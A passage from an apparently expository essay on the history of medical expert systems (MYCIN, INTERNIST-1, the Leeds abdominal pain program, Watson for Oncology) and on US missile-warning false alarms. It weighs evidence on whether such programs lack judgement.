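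The builders had more trouble with conflicting evidence. At first, MYCIN totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the first total to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of 0.8 would reduce the result to 0.199. Because this was just below the 0.2 threshold, the program treated the conclusion as unknown. This method sometimes led to wrong inferences.

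In about 1977, van Melle's new formula replaced the subtraction. When *a* and *b* have opposite signs, their sum is divided by 1 minus the smaller of their two sizes:

(*a* + *b*) / (1 − min(|*a*|, |*b*|))

With 0.999 for and 0.8 against, this gives 0.199 / 0.2, or 0.995, so a single contrary result no longer cancels a large amount of supporting evidence. A contrary result still has a large effect when the evidence is more evenly matched. In the *Streptococcus* example, a contrary result of 0.5 would reduce 0.736 to 0.236 / 0.5, or 0.472.

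### What the numbers mean

A certainty factor reflects how bad it would be to leave an organism untreated as well as how likely the organism is, so 0.736 for *Streptococcus* doesn't mean a 74 per cent chance. *Pseudomonas*, for example, often kills patients with burns and resists most common antibiotics, so the experts gave it extra weight in the rules for those patients. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the book, suggests that "importance" might be a better name for what the factors measure. This makes a factor hard to check, because counting how often patients with burns turn out to have *Pseudomonas* wouldn't show whether the number in the rule was right.

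The formula for supporting evidence also assumes that each result adds something new. A high fever and a high white cell count both indicate a severe infection, so rules that use them separately may count some of the same evidence twice. The builders acknowledge that nothing in MYCIN prevents this. The way an expert writes a rule can have a similar effect. Suppose any one of three signs is evidence of 0.5 for some disease, and a patient certainly has all three. One rule that joins the signs with "or" gives 0.5, but three separate rules bring the total to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875.

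MYCIN's builders had tried to derive certainty factors from probability theory, but they later called that justification flawed. David Heckerman showed in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* that the original definition was inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine the factors. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe recommend belief networks as a way around many of these limitations. Belief networks use ordinary probability to represent uncertain facts and the links between them.

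The exact numbers seem to have mattered little. In 1979, William Clancey and Greg Cooper ran ten meningitis cases repeatedly, rounding the factors in the rules more coarsely each time. With only the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the list of organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases, but the treatment stayed the same in seven of the ten. The sample was small, and the builders attribute the stability largely to the subject. One antibiotic often works against many organisms, so a program that had to identify a single organism would have had less room for error.

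Clancey had raised a different worry in a memo to his colleagues in 1976, when Victor Yu was writing rules for meningitis. Many of Yu's rules had very small factors, and he relied on the formula to add them up. Clancey objected that a doctor might look at the combination and think, "Hey, wait a minute, these 6 clauses can't appear together". His example was a patient whose signs suggest a fungal infection, but who has been taking corticosteroids that make no sense for the illness on her record. The doctor would want to know why somebody had prescribed them, while MYCIN would just combine the numbers.

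This is the objection to certainty factors that bears most directly on judgement, because it concerns noticing when facts don't fit together. Clancey preferred larger rules, each describing a combination of facts that makes sense as a whole. Yu agreed that the point about plausible combinations was good, but he thought his pieces of evidence were independent, and writing a rule for every combination would have taken far more rules. Even then, the experts would have had to think of the odd combinations themselves.

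### Choosing drugs and giving reasons

MYCIN ranks the candidate organisms by certainty factor, cuts the list at the largest gap and looks for drugs to cover every organism above the cut. In the version Shortliffe describes, each organism has a list of drugs, with the proportion of that organism's samples at Stanford's hospital that each drug worked against in the laboratory. For *Pseudomonas*, the proportion was 0.96 for gentamicin and 0.65 for carbenicillin. Unlike certainty factors, these figures are probabilities. If the laboratory has tested the patient's own organism, MYCIN uses that result instead.

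The program then checks whether anything about the patient rules out its first choice, and it tries to find one drug that works against several organisms. If a doctor has already started a treatment that may work, the program keeps that treatment even when it would have chosen another drug.

At any question, the doctor can type WHY, and MYCIN displays the rule it is evaluating. In one of van Melle's examples, the program asks whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. The first WHY displays a rule that would treat the answer as weak evidence (0.4) that the organism is a contaminant. A second WHY displays the rule that uses that finding to decide whether the organism is causing significant disease, and a third displays the rule about which organisms need treatment. Typing HOW shows how the program established something already on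 record. After the consultation, the doctor can also ask why MYCIN rejected a particular organism.

These explanations let doctors check which rules produced the advice and disregard it if they see a bad rule. However, they do not explain why the rules hold. If a doctor asks why alcoholism points to *Diplococcus pneumoniae* as a cause of meningitis, MYCIN cannot describe the mechanism. In Clancey and Letsinger's simple account, alcoholics breathe in their own secretions, which carry bacteria from the mouth to the lungs. MYCIN's rules do not even record that *Diplococcus pneumoniae* is a bacterium.

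### A patient with cholera

McCarthy gives an example of MYCIN's brittleness. If a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, it will recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were over.

McCarthy explains the failure in a later part of the same paper, *Common Sense Knowledge*. Cholera damages the intestines, and the patient can die from fluid loss while the antibiotic is still killing the bacteria. MYCIN's rules go straight from facts about the patient to a treatment, without predicting what will happen to the patient in the meantime. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of treatment, so the program usually didn't need to predict them for the infections the doctors had considered. The program also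 cannot represent illness or death. McCarthy knew of no AI formalism that conveniently handled two simultaneous processes.

He adds that a physician will presumably know that the diarrhoea needs treatment and will look elsewhere for how to treat it. The example therefore shows that MYCIN's advice was safe only for somebody who already knew what was missing from it, not that it would have killed anyone in a hospital. The same printout would be far more dangerous if a person with no medical training relied on it.

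Adding a rule to replace the lost fluid would fix this failure, just as one more rule would fix the bill for £0.00. But cholera was foreseeable. Doctors had known for well over a century that it kills, and MYCIN's builders had set out to cover other infections. The example is therefore good evidence that MYCIN was brittle, but weak evidence that designers cannot foresee such cases. McCarthy thought a general remedy would require common sense, which he considered an unsolved problem in AI.

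MYCIN rejected some cases it could not handle. Researchers came to understand the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and McCarthy reports that MYCIN replied "unrecognized response" to new bacteria. A doctor who saw that reply would at least know to look elsewhere. Cholera was more dangerous because MYCIN found the organism's name on its list and printed a prescription, without being able to check whether its rules covered everything that mattered about the patient.

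### What the doctor had to know first

According to the book's closing chapter, that list had 120 organisms, of which only 25 had rules linking them directly to evidence. The builders recommend programs like MYCIN for "closed world" problems, in which a limited vocabulary can describe every case. Infections come close to this only after someone has decided that the patient has a kind of infection the program covers. Shortliffe, too, called it a "dubious assumption" that the facts MYCIN could record included everything clinically relevant.

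Clancey and Letsinger noticed that the doctor must do a lot before the consultation begins. MYCIN can interpret a culture of the fluid around the brain and spine, but the doctor has to think of meningitis and order the culture first. The doctor also has to consider what else might be wrong, since the program can choose between only two infections. If a tumour is causing a patient's headache and fever, MYCIN may find no infection that needs antibiotics, but it cannot suggest the tumour.

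Clancey and Letsinger found this out because they wanted to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, who need to learn when to suspect meningitis. Their new program, NEOMYCIN, added rules for this, such as considering meningitis if a patient has a stiff neck and a headache. They also added broad groups of other causes, such as cancers and poisons, and general strategies for choosing between them. In a sample case, the user enters only that a four-year-old boy has double vision. NEOMYCIN puts meningitis on its list of possibilities and prompts the user to enter how long he has had the symptom.

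The version of NEOMYCIN in that example had only a rule or two for most of its hypotheses, so the example does not show how well such a program would diagnose real patients. It does suggest that rules can sometimes cover the step of suspecting a disease, which was part of what MYCIN had left to the doctor. But somebody still had to decide that the boy's double vision was a matter for a program about neurological signs.

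Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe MYCIN as a "shallow" system, with no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure them. They observe that the explicit knowledge in programs of this type often includes no statement of its limits, and they advised the people who build them to define the conditions under which the knowledge stops applying. A warning that the program does not cover intestinal infections would have been easy to write and would have dealt with McCarthy's cholera patient. Clancey's patient with the puzzling corticosteroids is a harder case, because nothing about her lies outside MYCIN's subject.

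## Did medical expert systems fail, and why?

Few doctors ever used medical expert systems in their daily work, but that doesn't prove the programs gave bad advice. MYCIN did well in its builders' studies. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, they intended from the start to test it on the hospital wards. They never did, so poor results with patients can't be why they retired its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978.

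### MYCIN against the specialists

The builders evaluated MYCIN's advice three times. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of their book, describes the first two studies, each of which used fifteen cases of bacteria in the blood. Specialists approved of about 75 per cent of the program's advice. This figure was hard to interpret, because nobody knew how often specialists would approve of each other's advice. The specialists also knew that they were judging a computer, and there were signs that this made them stricter.

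The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), compared MYCIN's prescriptions with those written by people. A physician who did not know how MYCIN handled meningitis chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. The researchers added the treatment the patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated them all without knowing who had written them or that one came from a program. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own or was a reasonable alternative.

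| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the prescription (out of 10) | Cases in which the prescription missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
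| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN got 52 acceptable ratings and the best faculty specialist got 50. The difference is small and the study used only ten cases, so it shows that the program was about as good as the specialists, not that it was better. Some of the "unacceptable" ratings reflect disagreement among experts. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin alone. The other four evaluators wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

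One of the ten patients had tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN prescribed treatment that would have worked against it, but five of the nine human prescribers, including two of the faculty specialists, did not. The patient had had headaches and other neurological symptoms for a week before coming to hospital, a subtle clue of the kind MYCIN checks for systematically. Yu and colleagues quote a maxim among physicians that "one has to think of the disease to recognize it". A rare disease stays in a program once somebody has entered it, so in this case reacting schematically was an advantage.

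The study fairly tested MYCIN's recommendations but not the steps left to the doctor, since every patient had infectious meningitis and someone had already written up the findings.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds

The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. It used Bayes's theorem, a formula for revising probabilities from new evidence, to compare each new patient with records of earlier ones. It was not strictly an expert system, because it had no if-then rules from specialists. But it applied a fixed procedure, as MYCIN did, and the team could check its answers against what surgeons found when they operated.

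In 1971 the team followed 304 patients. They entered the initial findings of the registrar, a surgeon of middle rank, into the program and kept its answers from the surgeons. The program's diagnosis was right in 91.8 per cent of cases, compared with 79.6 per cent for the most senior surgeon to see each patient. The surgeons performed more than twenty operations that proved unnecessary, and they left six patients with appendicitis waiting for over eight hours. If they had followed the program's diagnoses, they would have performed six unnecessary operations and delayed none of the appendicitis cases.

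The program could choose only among seven diagnoses, and eight of the patients had something else, such as a perforated cancer or a bleeding ovarian cyst. The team counted all eight as errors. They made up a little under 3 per cent of the Leeds patients, which gives a rough idea of how often a patient's condition is missing from a closed list. All eight needed urgent surgery, so these rare cases were also dangerous.

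The surgeons improved as the study went on. By the time the team had followed 552 patients, the share of inflamed appendices that burst before the operation had fallen from 36 to 4 per cent. When the trial closed in August 1972, the surgeons' results slipped back towards their old level.

A much larger trial, reported in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), tested whether the program would help elsewhere. It covered eight hospitals, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients, and this time the doctors could see the program's answers. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6 per cent of cases before the program was introduced and in 65.3 per cent afterwards. The share of burst appendices fell from 23.7 to 11.5 per cent. Fewer patients died, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

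The computer accounted for only part of this improvement. Some doctors received only a structured form for recording the patient's history and signs, and their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 56.7 per cent. With both the form and the computer, it was 64.8 per cent. The form therefore seems to have contributed more than the program. The trial mostly compared each hospital with its own past, so other changes over those years may also have helped.

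The program itself was right in only 68.2 per cent of the cases for which the researchers had its answer, far below the 91.8 per cent it scored in 1971. One reason is that doctors often didn't run the cases they considered obvious, and including those brought the figure to just over 70 per cent. Adams and colleagues also point out that the original study had relied on registrars, while the doctors in theirs were more junior. A doctor had to press on the abdomen and decide where it was tender before the program could use that finding, so some of the original accuracy must have come from the registrars' skill.

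### Programs for the whole of internal medicine

MYCIN and the Leeds program each covered a small part of medicine. INTERNIST-1, which Jack Myers, Harry Pople and Randolph Miller developed at the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover all of internal medicine and had profiles of more than 500 diseases. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, explain that the program gave a disease points for each of the patient's findings that it explained. It subtracted points for findings the disease didn't explain, and for findings the disease should have produced but didn't. When a disease led its nearest competitor by 90 points, the program concluded that the patient had it. The program then set aside everything that disease could explain and started again on the remaining findings. It could not withdraw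 a conclusion, even if later evidence contradicted it.

The team tested INTERNIST-1 on nineteen difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In each case, an expert discusses the patient before the pathologist reveals the diagnosis. Of the patients' 43 major diagnoses, INTERNIST-1 missed 18, the hospital's doctors missed 15, and the expert discussants missed 8. The program did almost as well as the hospital's doctors but much worse than the experts, and its developers judged it too unreliable to use on patients.

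They had started with 42 cases and rejected 23 because at least one major diagnosis was missing from the program's knowledge. They thought it unfair to test the program on diseases it didn't cover, which makes sense for measuring its reasoning. But a doctor with an undiagnosed patient cannot make the same selection, because nobody knows yet whether the program covers the disease.

INTERNIST-1's most frequent error, which it made six times, was to attribute a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it concluded that the patient had hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver disease, and attributed the patient's low blood potassium to it. But low potassium can itself bring on encephalopathy, so it must have had another cause, which the program should have searched for. The profile of the disease listed its causes and effects together, so the program couldn't distinguish them.

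This is quite close to what people mean when they say that a program lacks judgement. INTERNIST-1 counted the potassium as explained because it was on the program's list, without checking whether the explanation made sense. Its developers drew the more practical conclusion that the disease profiles should separate causes from effects. However, in 11 of the 18 instances where the program missed a diagnosis, the hospital's doctors, the discussant or both missed it too.

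Later diagnostic programs had similar trouble. In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1, on 105 difficult cases written up by ten expert clinicians. On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts thought reasonable. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered but found relevant when they saw them. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs for physicians who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest, though that ability is already much of the skill that the programs were supposed to provide.

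### Formulas against experts

Psychologists began comparing people with fixed procedures long before MYCIN. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of predictions such as who would do well in training or commit another crime. Each study compared predictions made by combining information in a formula with predictions made by a person thinking about the case. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the person.

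William Grove, David Zald and colleagues confirmed this on a larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), an analysis of 136 studies in health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and people were in 6 to 16 per cent, depending on how the researchers defined "clearly better". In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Formulas kept their advantage even when the judges were more experienced.

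Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even crude formulas can predict better than experts. In one of his examples, the ratings that an admissions committee at the University of Oregon gave to graduate applicants had a correlation of only 0.19 with the faculty's ratings of the same students some years later, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula that gave equal weight to the applicants' test scores, previous grades and the quality of their previous college reached 0.48. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. They give grades more weight on some days than on others, or let one striking detail crowd out the rest, while a formula applies the same weights to every applicant.

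In Dawes's account, people still choose the variables, so his results don't affect Kant and Dreyfus's point about relevance. But they do show that, contrary to a common assumption, more human judgement usually makes the prediction worse once someone has decided which facts matter.

Meehl himself described the main exception, known as the broken-leg case. Suppose a formula gives a probability of 0.9 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, because hardly anyone in the data had one, and you would be foolish to stick to it. This is a simple example of the unforeseen-case claim, and Meehl thought that the person was right to override the formula.

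People are too quick to treat a case as an exception to a statistical rule. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, describes a study in which psychologists tried to identify progressive brain damage from intelligence tests. A statistical rule got 83 per cent of the cases right, and experienced clinicians working without it got 58 per cent. When the clinicians could see the rule's answer and were free to overrule it, they got 75 per cent. The rule helped them, but they would have done better still by always accepting its answer.

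Suppose a formula is right in 80 cases out of 100. A clinician corrects five of its 20 errors because she notices decisive facts that the formula doesn't include. She also thinks she sees something special about ten of the 80 patients the formula had right, and wrongly overrules it there too. She ends up right in 75 cases, five fewer than the formula alone. She can truthfully describe five patients she saved from the formula's errors, but she may never find out about the ten she got wrong.

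So letting a person overrule the machine improves decisions only if that person can tell real exceptions from imaginary ones. A broken leg is an easy exception because anyone can verify it and its effect is nearly certain. Neither is true of a clinician's feeling that a patient is somehow different. These studies also concern repeated predictions, where someone can collect the outcomes and fit a formula to them, so they provide much less evidence about situations that have never occurred before.

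### Why doctors did not use the programs

If fixed procedures can match specialists in some tasks, why did so few doctors use them? In *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, Peter Szolovits and Stephen Pauker, who had studied these programs since the 1970s, suggest that the greatest obstacle was perhaps getting data into them. Hospitals had few usable electronic records, so doctors had to type in each patient's details, often in a different format and vocabulary for each program. In the sample consultation that the INTERNIST-1 team published, the user enters 65 findings before the program's first question, and each finding has to come from the program's list of about 3,550 terms.

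After the eight-hospital trial, 76 doctors answered a survey about the program. About 30 per cent complained that it took too much time when they were busy, but only four disapproved of it on principle, and nearly all wanted it to be more widely available. The survey may overstate doctors' approval, since these hospitals had agreed to take part. Even so, doctors ran the program themselves in fewer than half of the cases where they were supposed to, and research assistants ran it in many of the others. A hospital without paid assistants would presumably have used it less.

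Somebody also had to keep the knowledge up to date. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that writing the profile of a single disease usually took two to four weeks of full-time work and involved reading 50 to 250 articles. The project took about 50 person-years of this work. When Pople designed a successor that could represent severity and the course of an illness over time, Myers replied that he did not have another person-century of work left in him.

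Miller estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by only 1 to 3 per cent a year, whereas the best treatments change within a few years. A program like MYCIN, which recommended drugs, therefore took more work to maintain than one that only diagnosed. Yu and colleagues had listed frequent updating among the reasons for MYCIN's good results, and without it the program would have kept recommending the antibiotics in use in 1978.

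The law is harder to assess as an explanation. Yu and colleagues listed the legal implications as an open question, along with cost and whether doctors would accept the program. Since MYCIN was never used on the wards, no court had to decide who was liable for its advice. But a doctor who followed a program's advice would still have been responsible for the result, so she had good reason to check its reasoning, which takes time. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits thought it unreasonable for physicians to rely on a program that could not explain itself. This problem does concern judgement, in the sense of taking responsibility for a decision, and it would remain even if the program were always right.

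Some developers came to blame the role they had given their programs. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) described a model in which the doctor enters everything about the patient, waits, and receives a diagnosis. They thought this model had contributed to the poor acceptance of diagnostic programs, including their own INTERNIST-1. According to *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, they redesigned the program as QMR to put the user in control. The change also makes sense in Meehl's terms, because a doctor generally knows things about a patient that she cannot type in, and an oracle gives her no opportunity to use them.

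Most of these obstacles would have applied equally to a program with perfect judgement, but brittleness would not. Schwartz and colleagues argued that rules look independent but interact in ways the people who write them cannot easily predict, so adding knowledge to a program may disturb what was already there. They noted that rule-based programs had succeeded mostly outside medicine, for example in finding faults on telephone lines, and that a missed fault is easier to tolerate than a missed disease.

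Szolovits and Pauker give an example of how interacting diseases can mislead a program. One disease raises the level of some ion in the blood and another lowers it, so a patient with both may have a normal level. A program that links each disease to its usual abnormality will count the normal reading as evidence against both. Treatments routinely cause the same difficulty, because doctors give them to cancel the effects of a disease.

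The obvious remedy is a program that reasons about causes in complicated cases and uses simple associations in the rest. Szolovits and Pauker ask how such a program could recognise that a case is more complicated than it looks without treating every case as complicated. Experienced doctors seem to manage this, but in the early 1990s nobody knew a general way to program it. Of the technical problems in this literature, this one comes closest to what computers cannot do, according to the argument about judgement.

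But programs with no such ability did come into medical use. In *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (1994), Miller calls it misleading to say that no diagnostic system is in widespread use, because many simple ones had become common. Schwartz and colleagues mention programs that interpret lung-function tests and electrophoresis, a laboratory technique that separates the proteins in a sample. Such programs analyse the results of a single test, so they need far less information than INTERNIST-1 did. They have no more judgement than MYCIN. Their success suggests that doctors will accept a schematic program if it takes little effort to use. But ease of use may not be the only reason for their success, because tasks that need little typing also tend to be narrow, with few strange cases.

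### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, had almost the opposite history to MYCIN's. Hospitals bought it, and doubts about its advice came later. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, a lung cancer patient was already bleeding severely, and the program suggested a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. The patient was apparently invented. Healthcare Dive notes that, according to STAT, no patients died as a result of the bad advice.

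IBM and doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained the program. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds* says that, according to the documents, the fault lay in the training, which used a few hypothetical cases instead of real patients and relied on the treatment preferences of a few specialists. IBM told Fortune (2018) that the report was neither accurate nor timely, that the program now covered 13 cancers, and that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products.

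The public evidence, mainly journalists' reports on leaked slides and a company's denials, is much weaker than the evidence on MYCIN, and a list of bad recommendations does not show how often the program made them. If the slides are accurate, the fault was in training the program on cases that a few people had invented. People who invent cases leave out whatever they don't think of, much as the designers in Smith's and Thompson's examples did when they wrote a specification. Training on examples did not remove that problem, because the examples reflected only what those few people thought cancer patients were like.

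Accounts of Watson's failure often include a project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which had ended by 2017. Best Practice AI quotes reports that the project missed deadlines, changed its focus several times and never reached the planned trials at other hospitals. It also quotes IBM's statement that this work was separate from Watson for Oncology. The audit that made the project notorious examined how MD Anderson had bought the system. Engadget (2017) reported that the auditors stressed they were giving no opinion on Watson's abilities. The episode provides evidence about managing a large project, but very little about whether a computer can judge.

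### How much did a lack of judgement matter?

MYCIN gives the least support to the claim that these systems failed because they lacked judgement. Its verdicts were as good as the specialists', and it never reached the stage where doctors on the wards could reject it. The Leeds program gives the claim little more support. It did better than senior surgeons in its first trial and seems to have helped junior doctors in the second, and the main complaint was about how long it took.

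The broad diagnostic programs are a better example. INTERNIST-1 accepted explanations that made no sense and could not reconsider them. Its developers gave this as one of their reasons for not using it on patients. But, as with the bill for £0.00, a differently built program might have done better. QMR had the same weakness and was still useful as a source of suggestions, once doctors were free to ignore most of them.

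None of these trials properly tested whether a program can detect that a case is outside its competence, which is the ability the argument is about. The MYCIN study included only patients with meningitis, and the INTERNIST-1 team removed every case with a major diagnosis that the program did not cover. Only the Leeds team kept such patients in, and there were eight of them. A proper test would have required mixing in patients with unlisted diseases and counting how often the program declined to answer. The doctors would have needed the same test, since two of Stanford's specialists knew the tuberculosis patient's symptoms but treated something else.

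## What caused the American false alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1980?

Unlike the researchers who tested MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, the operators of a missile-warning system cannot choose their cases. American operators have had to assess echoes from the moon, a falling piece of rocket and a simulated war. How much these false alarms reveal about fixed procedures depends on what caused each one.

### The warning chain

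After two alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes a system that looked for missiles in two ways. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket engine shortly after launch, and some minutes later radars on the ground tracked the missile. Something that causes a false reading on a heat sensor is unlikely to cause one on a radar as well, so officers could check one against the other. They had to do it quickly, because a missile from Soviet territory would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner.

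The data went to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command responsible for warning of an attack, whose command post was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data straight to all four posts. An officer at SAC could therefore compare a display fed by the sensors with one fed by NORAD.

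When something suspicious appeared, the duty officers at the four posts discussed it in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started precautions to help the forces survive an attack. The highest level, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the President.

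Between January 1979 and June 1980, the posts held 3,703 routine display conferences, or nearly seven a day. They held another 147 conferences, about two a week, on possible threats to North America. They also held four threat assessment conferences, but nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. The routine conferences all followed a real physical signal or a change to the sensors. NORAD estimated that faulty equipment produced another two or three false reports a year, but nobody kept records of these before June 1980.

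So the officers had constant practice in dismissing false signals, which probably made them calm and sceptical. But Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser on Soviet affairs, complained in a November 1979 memo of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me" (quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012).

Two of the four threat assessments began with real objects in the sky. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes one of them. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A radar had reported a missile from a submarine off the coast of Oregon, but it had picked up part of a rocket that was about to fall out of orbit. In a memo on the call, which the Archive has also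 published, Odom describes hearing NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left. The duty officer considered a more urgent conference that would have included Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

The other case involved real missiles, launched by Soviet forces in training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that they came from the Kuril Islands in the Soviet Far East, where launches were not unusual. The radar data left some doubt about where one missile was heading, and the possible area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The system correctly detected the launch, though the target was uncertain, so it is hard to call this a false alarm.

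### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, a new radar at Thule in Greenland sent NORAD signs of a massive Soviet missile attack. Borning reports that the warning system rated the attack as 99.9 per cent certain. The radar had detected the rising moon, which nobody had thought about when specifying how the system should act.

The Thule radar mistook the moon for missiles, and the usual explanation is that it matched the moon's echoes to the wrong pulses. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from a missile 3,000 miles away returns in about a thirtieth of a second, and one from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. If the radar sends out many pulses in that time, it can match the late echo of an old pulse to a recent one and place the moon as close as a missile. If this explanation is right, the system reported a wrong distance even though its arithmetic was sound.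 The arithmetic relied on the assumption that each echo came from a recent pulse, which was true for every object the designers had in mind.

The figure of 99.9 per cent is a reason to be cautious about such numbers in general. A system can presumably weigh only the explanations its designers gave it. If they did not include the moon, even an excellent match with "missiles" was weak evidence of real missiles.

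Little is recorded about how people responded. The National Security Archive says only that the command quickly understood the report to be false. In an often-repeated story, NORAD's deputy commander, the Canadian Air Marshal Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, which made a Soviet attack on North America that day unlikely. If the story is true, it is an example of what Thompson thought people could do and special-purpose systems could not. Khrushchev's travel plans are normally irrelevant to reading a radar, so no specification for one would mention them.

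### A simulated attack on the live displays

In November 1979 NORAD was testing new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack. On the morning of 9 November, the simulated attack appeared on the live displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles on their way to North America.

Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains why the 1979 alarm was more frightening than earlier ones. The display showed the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and did not look like a local glitch. People who write test scenarios try to make them realistic, so an officer who looked only at NORAD's display had little chance of spotting the mistake.

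Officers found the mistake by checking the sensor data. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, prepared Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report on the event for President Carter to read. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed signs that did not fit a real attack. The satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. The conference concluded in less than six minutes that the threat was false.

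By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the airborne command post from which the President would direct a nuclear war, without the President on board. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces were also put on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and that bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association also describes a full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered extra alert measures for any nuclear forces. Although Brown had an interest in reassuring the President, he was writing secretly, within two weeks of the event, to someone who could have checked, so his account seems more reliable. The later accounts may include details from June 1980, when bomber crews did go to their aircraft.

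The cause of the 1979 alarm is less certain than most retellings suggest. The computers displayed the attack that their data described, so UPI (2019) is misleading when it says that NORAD's systems "interpreted" a drill as a real attack. Another common account is that someone loaded the wrong tape, which is roughly what the Pentagon told reporters at the time. The National Security Archive considers this a distortion, because the test software had been running on the new computers and somehow reached the regular display.

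NORAD spent four months investigating how the 1979 false alarm happened. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that the investigators could not replicate the precise failure. He left open whether the cause was "human error, computer error, or a combination of both". At the time, NORAD was running tests on equipment connected to the live system. Its officers had recommended a separate computer for testing, but their superiors had turned the request down for lack of funds.

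### Twos in place of zeros

On 28 May 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and the display at the reserve centre in Maryland showed 9,000, according to Brown's later report to Carter. The warnings disappeared within seconds, and nobody called a conference.

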